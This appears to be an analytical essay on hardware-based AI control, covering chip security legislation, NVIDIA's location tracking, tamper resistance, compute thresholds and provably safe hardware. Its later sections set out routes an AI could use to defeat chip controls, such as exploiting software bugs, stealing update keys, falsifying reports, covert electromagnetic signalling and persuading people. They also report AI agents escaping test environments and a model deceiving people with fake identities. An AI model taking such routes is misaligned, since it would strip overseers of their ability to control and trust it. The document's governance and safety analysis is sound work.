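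If researchers found a training method that reliably produced good goals, examiners could certify the method instead of testing each model, and chips could check that developers had used it. No known method is trusted to be that reliable.

### Limits on speed and force

Another response is to put physical limits on what an AI can do instead of relying on a judgement about its goals. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, calls this "hardware based alignment". The hardware would limit a robot's speed, force and reach whatever its software did, much as a circuit breaker trips at a certain current whatever the cause.

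A 10-kilogram part of a robot's arm moving at 2 metres per second has ½ × 10 × 2² = 20 joules of kinetic energy. At 0.25 metres per second, it has only about 0.3 joules. If a separate circuit cuts the motor's power above that lower speed, a blow from the arm would do much less damage, whether the cause was a dangerous goal, a software error or a hacker.

Despite its name, this is capability control in Bostrom's sense, because it limits what a robot can do without changing its goals. A robot that hoards keys would still hoard them, but more slowly. The limits also suit robots better than chatbots, because a limit on force would not stop a model from helping someone design a weapon through text.

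Young's argument for physical limits rests partly on two theoretical results, which he presents as his own, from work still in progress. One is about an AI that checks whether it has interpreted its instructions correctly. In a simplified version, each ambiguous term has two possible meanings, and the AI must find a combination that satisfies every constraint. Young says he has proved that this problem is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case quickly. With 50 ambiguous terms there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, and checking a billion per second would take up to 13 days. However, NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and programs often solve large problems of this type quickly.

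The other result says that a specification can never fully capture a concept such as harm. If O is what really counts as harm and I is the AI's specification of it, Young claims:

I(O; I) < H(O)

H(O) is the uncertainty about whether something is harmful, and I(O; I) is the amount of that uncertainty that the specification removes. For example, if half of all possible actions are harmful, H(O) is 1 bit. A specification that classifies 90% of harmful actions and 90% of harmless ones correctly removes about 0.53 bits and leaves 0.47. Standard information theory shows only that I(O; I) can't be greater than H(O). To show that it is always smaller, Young has to assume that the meaning of harm always depends partly on things outside the specification. That is plausible, but someone who thinks a complete specification is possible would reject it. The case for limits on speed and force doesn't depend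 on this assumption, since software can fail for more ordinary reasons.

### The US Chip Security Act and NVIDIA's location checks

US lawmakers have focused on chip location because they want to know whether restricted chips are reaching China. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026.

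A manufacturer might be able to comply with the committee's version of the Chip Security Act without changing its chips. The text, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on the advanced chips the bill covers when they go abroad. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the customer's site would count. ZDNet Korea reports that the bill doesn't require location tracking or a remote off-switch, and that the government could waive some of the rules to protect American competitiveness. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that a company could hide chips before a predictable inspection. Random inspections would avoid this problem.

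The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring. By early December 2026, it was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it, with few changes, to the annual defence bill after Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has done every year for half a century.

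Supporters of the Chip Security Act say the current rules are too easy to evade. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argues in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* that China's AI still depends heavily on American technology, some of it smuggled. In the month the House panel voted on the act, the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants every exported chip to have a tag showing its destination country.

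The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". A former congressman quotes this in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) and warns that customers may turn to Chinese chips. He compares the bill with satellite export controls he voted for in 1998, which encouraged foreign companies to build satellites without American parts. The commercial risk seems real, especially if the checks are expensive or customers suspect a hidden off-switch. The claim that the mechanisms are untested has become less convincing since NVIDIA itself started requiring location checks.

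In December 2025, NVIDIA described its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, as optional. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to become official partners. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require the software for all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The software lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits, and NVIDIA will continue to inspect sites in person. NVIDIA says it wants to work with Congress against smuggling and that the software already covers more than 100,000 chips.

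NVIDIA gave no start date and did not explain how it would verify locations during an audit, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company has not disclosed any penalties. The service can attest only the two newest generations of chips, which leaves out the H100s on sale in Shenzhen. It also has no way to disable a chip, as Jacobs noted in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* when the software first appeared. A chip that turns up in the wrong country or stops reporting will therefore keep running until someone finds it and switches it off.

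## How well would hardware-based control hold?

NVIDIA's customers keep its chips in their own buildings, so a control on a chip has to work even when the customer can open the machine. How well it holds depends on who is trying to bypass it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) distinguishes companies, well-resourced groups outside government, and states. For the first two, a control is strong enough if bypassing it costs more than obeying the rules. States may be willing to pay almost anything, so for them Ansari requires only that an attack leave evidence that inspectors can find later.

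An analog device may have no rule to break, because its owner can use the network inside it for any purpose. The hardware only makes it difficult to move that network elsewhere, so someone trying to defeat the control would mainly need to find a way to copy the network.

### An owner with physical access

A company that wanted to avoid a licence fee or a reporting rule would probably begin with software. It might look for bugs in the code that checks licences, or disguise training as other work. Ansari thinks existing techniques, such as firmware that runs only if the manufacturer has signed it, can in principle deal with this. Physical tampering is a more serious problem. Ansari cites a RAND report which found that the security features of NVIDIA's H100 don't protect the chip from physical attack, because NVIDIA designed them for cloud computers that several customers share.

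Trusted execution environments have a similar weakness. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that these protected areas of a processor are supposed to prevent the company running a chip, such as a cloud provider, from seeing its customers' data and computations. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix published tests of these protections on Intel and AMD processors they had physical access to. They extracted secret keys, including some that could undermine NVIDIA's protected mode for AI chips, according to SC Media. CyberInsider reports that their equipment cost less than $1,000.

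Attestation failed too, which matters more for governing AI. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the researchers forged a signed report with nonsensical contents, and it passed verification at Intel's highest level of trust. A remote inspector relying on such reports would not have detected the forgery.

Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), says the company had already declared such physical attacks outside the scope of its protections. The Hacker News (2025) reports that AMD takes the same position and plans no fix, and that there is no evidence of anyone using the attack outside research. The manufacturers' position makes some sense for cloud computing, where a provider caught breaking into its own servers would lose its customers. It makes much less sense for regulation, because the person with physical access is the one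 the rule is supposed to restrain. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that components like these would also become much bigger targets if governments relied on them.

The finding doesn't show that a FlexHEG chip would fail in the same way, because Petrie and colleagues would put the memory and all the other components inside the sealed enclosure, which an owner would have to get through first. But large data centres need constant repairs. Petrie and Aarne note that when Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. Repairs become expensive if technicians can't open the enclosures, but letting them do so makes it easy to disguise tampering as repair.

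Random inspections would help, because a company has to keep its cheating secret from its own staff as well as from regulators. This is difficult but not impossible: Petrie and Aarne point out that dozens of Volkswagen employees were involved in the changes that let its cars cheat in emissions tests. If inspectors always recognise an altered chip when they examine one, their chance of finding at least one is about:

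1 − (1 − share of chips altered)^(number inspected)

In a data centre with 10,000 chips, an owner who alters 1,000 of them for a secret training run has a 99.5% chance of being caught by an inspection of 50 chips. An owner who alters only 10 has a 5% chance. Aarne and Petrie write in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) that extracting a powerful model may require compromising only one device. Inspections therefore work well against large-scale training but badly against theft.

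The owner of an analog device would have to measure or distil it, which could be slow and expensive. But both methods consist largely of giving the device inputs and recording the outputs, so an outsider would find them hard to distinguish from normal use. Attestation also works poorly for analog devices because their weights drift, so the fingerprint would keep changing. An inspector would therefore have to accept any network that behaved closely enough to the approved one, and some of these might behave differently in situations the inspector didn't test.

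Physical differences between individual devices may be more useful for protecting digital chips. Petrie and Aarne discuss enclosures that work as physical unclonable functions, where a chip derives its secret key from small irregularities in the material around it. Cutting into the enclosure changes the irregularities and destroys the key. Hinton's mortal hardware similarly ties a whole network to one object, but with these enclosures only the key has to be impossible to copy.

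### A state

Petrie and Aarne distinguish between a state that secretly cheats on an agreement and one that breaks it openly. A state cheating in secret may have hundreds of specialists working to defeat the controls, but it has to worry about inspections and foreign intelligence agencies. A state that breaks the agreement openly could assign thousands. A seal that only reveals tampering is useless against such a state, because it is not hiding the tampering. The enclosure would have to disable the chip before the attackers could reach the controls.

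States can probably defeat the best enclosures available now, according to Petrie and Aarne, but the cost per chip is hard to estimate. Ansari thinks modifying thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible even for a very capable state. Petrie and Aarne are less sure, and suggest that a state might turn the work into a routine process. The disagreement depends mostly on the cost per chip. If each chip took $5,000 and half a day at a workbench, a state with 500 workbenches could convert 100,000 chips in 100 days for $500 million. That seems affordable for a government that thinks its security depends on AI. At $500,000 per chip, the same project would cost $50 billion, and the state might prefer to build its own chips.

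Petrie and colleagues want FlexHEG to eventually withstand attacks by states, but accept that early versions may have to be less secure. Petrie and Aarne argue that security needn't be perfect if breaking the rules isn't worth it. They compare this with the Biological Weapons Convention, which they say made secret violations more expensive. The example is awkward because the Soviet Union ran a very large secret biological weapons programme after signing the convention.

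A state may also refuse to install the controls. A remote off-switch gives whoever holds the keys power over another country's data centres, and Ansari expects chip-importing states to resist this. Using the switch could require the agreement of several governments, but Ansari says nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail. The controls might also contain a hidden weakness that lets a rival disable the chips or introduce errors that are hard to trace. Petrie and Aarne compare introducing such errors to the Stuxnet computer worm's sabotage of Iran's nuclear centrifuges.

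Analog hardware has one advantage against foreign spies, which is that they would find it harder to steal a model unnoticed. A spy can copy a digital file without removing the original, so the owner may never discover the theft. If a model exists only in one analog device, the quickest way to steal it is to take the device, and the owner will notice that it is missing. The protection is weaker if the spy can query the device for months, and it disappears if the weights came from a file that still exists.

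### Someone in the supply chain

Ansari thinks states pose a more serious threat through sabotage during design or manufacture than through attacks on finished chips. An attacker who opens chips has to repeat the work for each one, but a hidden flaw in the design reaches every chip in a production run. The attacker must still get the flaw past design reviews and factory tests. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) warns that flaws introduced before fabrication can stay undetected until the chips are in use.

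Aarne and Petrie describe a demanding system of oversight. Every guarantee processor would go through automated tests by someone other than its manufacturer. International staff would watch the factories, and customers would receive random selections of chips, so that an attacker couldn't arrange to buy a particular batch. Inspectors would also choose about one finished device in 1,000 for much more thorough tests, including detailed images of the chip. The chance that at least one of n compromised devices is in the sample is:

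1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance that the sample includes at least one compromised device is 63% if 1,000 devices are compromised, but only about 10% if 100 are. Above 10,000, the sample is almost certain to include one.

But sampling helps only if the examiners can recognise a bad device. If someone has put the flaw into the approved design, the images will match the design. Aarne and Petrie mention old suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards in this way. They suggest that rival blocs of countries could each supply a processor built to the same specification, and the device would lock itself if their outputs differed. A hidden flaw in one processor would then do little unless the other had it too. They think this might raise the overhead from 5% to 10% of the cost of a chip, which seems cheap for a check that neither side has to take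 on trust. The blocs would still need an enclosure they both trusted, or one enclosure inside another.

Sabotage could be harder to find in analog chips. A digital chip should give the exact answer on every test, but an analog chip is allowed small errors. Kaya's experiments with quantized models showed that the pattern of errors can matter more than their size. A manufacturer who knew which weights a chip would hold might therefore make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests while keeping every component within its tolerance. Such sabotage would be much harder on a chip that learned after leaving the factory, because the manufacturer wouldn't know in advance what each component would do.

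### Limits that need no attack

People can also avoid a control by using chips that don't have it. Petrie and Aarne report that the total computing power of installed NVIDIA chips grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year. At that rate, today's chips would make up only 8% of the total after three years, but most would still work. Aarne and Petrie propose a register of powerful chips without controls, so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

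New controls will also take years to arrive. According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a standard for defending AI systems against states, chip designers must include such features before the design is final, so buyers have to ask for them early. Ansari cites an estimate of five and a half to eight years before enough chips have the controls, a little longer than Petrie and Aarne's.

Other manufacturers may catch up. A few companies, mainly TSMC, Samsung and Intel, make nearly all advanced processors, and Ansari's analysis relies on this because governments can put pressure on a few companies much more easily than on many. Chinese manufacturers are trying to match them, and Ansari thinks controls may be practical for about as long as they take to develop. A secret factory for advanced chips would be hard to hide because it would be large and use a lot of electricity. Analog chips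 could be harder to track if, like Anatrix's AX100, they don't need the most advanced factories.

The amount of computation needed for a given ability also falls as researchers find better methods. The rate is uncertain, and it may differ between abilities. The table shows what would happen to an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today under two assumed rates. The last column gives the number of chips needed to train it in 90 days, if each performs 10¹⁵ operations per second without interruption:

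| Yearly fall in computation needed | Operations needed after three years | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 12,900 |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 480 |
| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10²³ | 60 |

Real training runs are less efficient, so they would need more chips, but the ratios would be the same. A regulator could probably find 12,900 advanced chips in one place, but sixty would fit in a few racks and could be old ones. At the threefold rate, the chips already in use could train 27 times as many models with this ability in three years as they can today. The computation needed to train such a model would also fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about two years, or after 15 months at the sixfold rate.

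A developer can use even less computation by fine-tuning an existing model. Ansari reports that this typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. A limit on training also doesn't cover the computation a model uses afterwards, such as when it reasons at length or produces many answers and picks the best. Ansari cites Hooker, who argues that the relationship between computation and risk is too uncertain for fixed thresholds to work for long.

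Training also doesn't have to take place on one site. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers spread across continents, though it is unclear whether this approach can keep up with the best models. One of these projects, INTELLECT-1, exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. Ansari also cites a claim that large-scale training can now be done with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. If so, a training run's exchanges that would have taken 50 years under the cap on communication would take only six months. A developer could also divide a run between cloud companies to stay below a reporting limit. One analysis found that the 5.8 × 10²³ operations used to train BLOOM, an open language model, could in theory be hidden by splitting them into 58 separate jobs.

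Controls on chips still have some value despite these trends. Better methods help developers with large clusters too, so the most capable models will probably still need the most computation, and governments can keep watching the largest clusters. If a dangerous ability appears there first, everyone else has some time to prepare before developers with less computation can reproduce it. How much that time helps depends on the ability. Three years might be long enough to repair vulnerable software, but there may be no good defence against some biological weapons, however long people have to prepare.

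### An AI more able than its overseers

An AI on a controlled chip can't open the enclosure itself, so it would have to find a mistake in the control software, obtain the keys that authorise updates, or persuade someone to help. This would mostly take thinking time. A software mistake could also be the easiest to exploit repeatedly, because the same one might work on every chip of that design. If the AI could also falsify the chip's reports, its overseers might not notice.

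According to Egan's CNN report *Godfather of AI*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the summer of 2026 that AI agents had broken into outside systems. In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the agents had first escaped their test environments. These incidents are strong evidence that software containment can fail, but they don't show whether the agents could have defeated sealed chips, expiring licences or limits built into the hardware.

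Hinton told CNN that he doesn't expect people to keep control of much smarter systems by outthinking them. He also noted that an attacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. But the overseers have some advantages, because they choose the hardware, can switch it off, and can use other AI systems to look for mistakes before the chips go into production. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* surveys ways to use language models for this, such as working out what an attacker might try and writing tests for it. Weaker models that people trust might find many of the mistakes that a stronger model would exploit, but they aren't guaranteed to find all of them.

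A very capable AI might also use its hardware in ways that the designers hadn't considered. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* says that advanced models could communicate in secret by varying the electromagnetic signals that their chips give off. For the most sensitive systems, it requires racks whose shielding cuts the power of signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion. The threat is speculative, and the AI would need a person or device outside to receive the message.

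Thompson's evolved circuit used stray effects in its chip that he couldn't fully explain, which is a reason not to dismiss the idea completely. Analog hardware that learns by exploiting its own peculiarities could be particularly hard to check for hidden channels, because nobody has a list of those peculiarities.

### Hardware with mathematical proofs

One response to a very capable opponent is to rely on something that intelligence can't overcome. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, point out that even a superintelligent AI can't prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. They propose that powerful chips should run only programs that come with a proof of safety:

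1. People, with help from AI, write a precise specification of what a program must never do.
2. An AI writes a program and a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification.
3. The chip checks the proof.
4. The chip runs the program only if the proof is valid.

The AI that writes the proof doesn't have to be trustworthy, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker for a large mathematical library that is only 300 lines long. Finding a proof can be extremely slow, since the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length, but dividing the proof into parts helps. If each step doubles the possibilities, a 40-step proof has about a trillion candidates, while two separate 20-step proofs have only about 2 million in total.

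They also argue that this may be the only guaranteed path to safety. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that any statement that is true in every situation its assumptions allow has a proof. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it. The argument is sound for a machine that the assumptions describe completely. But people may fail to find a proof that exists, and the shortest one may be too long to write down. A proof may also be missing only because the assumptions leave out a fact that makes the real machine safe.

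Alfonseca and colleagues used the theory of computation to argue that containment is impossible, because nobody can ensure that a sufficiently complex AI never takes an unsafe action. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* raises the concern that popular summaries present this as showing that complex AI can't be designed without unintended consequences. Results of this type generally rule out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every possible program. Tegmark and Omohundro don't need such a procedure, because their chips would reject any program without a proof, including many safe ones.

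The practical objections are more serious. A proof applies to a mathematical description of a device, and the actual device may differ. The description might treat every voltage as a clear 0 or 1, while a real chip also has heat, noise and manufacturing defects. Someone also has to confirm that the chip in the data centre matches the one described in the proof, which again depends on inspections and supply chains. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that much of this work remains. Their list of open problems includes a formal theory of hardware and proofs that a device would detect every physically possible attack. They also warn that parts designed to destroy a chip when someone tampers with it could let an attacker disable the chip.

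Even a correct proof covers only what is in the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro repeat a well-known claim that the code preventing an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was eight zeros for 15 years. If so, a proof that the lock opened only for the correct code would have been valid throughout. It is fairly easy to specify that nobody can log in without a password, but much harder to specify that a program must not contribute to a pandemic, because that depends on biology and on how people use the program's output. A speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* says that proofs about biology would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

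Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that the powerful systems people use will generally be ordinary code, not neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. An AI would produce this code from what a network has learned. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes what he calls a toy example, in which an automated method extracted a program for adding numbers from a trained network and his team proved that the program was correct for all numbers. Nobody knows whether the method could work for a model with a trillion weights, or whether the resulting code would be as capable as the network.

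Proofs could still be very useful for the software that checks licences and fingerprints, which is small compared with an AI model and has rules that are easy to state. Engineers have proved important properties of seL4, the core of an operating system, though it took an enormous effort. Similar proofs for a guarantee processor could remove many of the software mistakes that an AI might exploit on every chip at once. They would do less to stop a state with a good laboratory, which can attack the parts of the device that the proofs don't cover.

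This approach doesn't combine well with mortal computation. A proof requires an accurate description of the device, but Hinton's proposal saves money by doing without one. If hardware is impossible to copy because nobody fully understands it, developers can't expect to prove much about what it will do.

### Acting through networks and people

An AI can affect the world without leaving its chip. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, and its chip allows only 1 megabyte of data to leave each day. Sending out the weights would take about 5,500 years. But a megabyte holds roughly 170,000 words, so the AI could still send hundreds of long emails every day. It could use them to hire people, give instructions to other AI systems or persuade someone to remove the limit.

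There is already some evidence of AI systems deceiving people without being told to. Egan reports that, according to the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's most advanced model used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code. A model on an analog device that no one could copy could send the same messages. It would be easier to stop, because its overseers would only have to switch off one machine, but they would have to realise in time what it was doing. Anything it had already started on other computers, or persuaded people to do, could continue without it.

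The other machines that an AI uses may also have no controls. Proofs about the chip it runs on don't cover an old server in another country, or a laboratory that accepts orders by email. Tegmark and Omohundro propose extending proven hardware to DNA synthesis machines, drones and chip factories. Securing each of these would close off one route to serious harm, and some may be worth securing for other reasons. But the plan then depends on replacing equipment worldwide, including equipment whose owners don't want the controls.

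Overseers could restrict the AI's messages much more tightly, for example by allowing only yes-or-no answers to questions they choose. This would make manipulation harder but would remove most of the reasons for having such an AI. If they allow longer answers, they have to judge the contents. A chip can count the words in an engineering plan and confirm which model wrote it, but someone still has to decide whether the plan is safe to follow.
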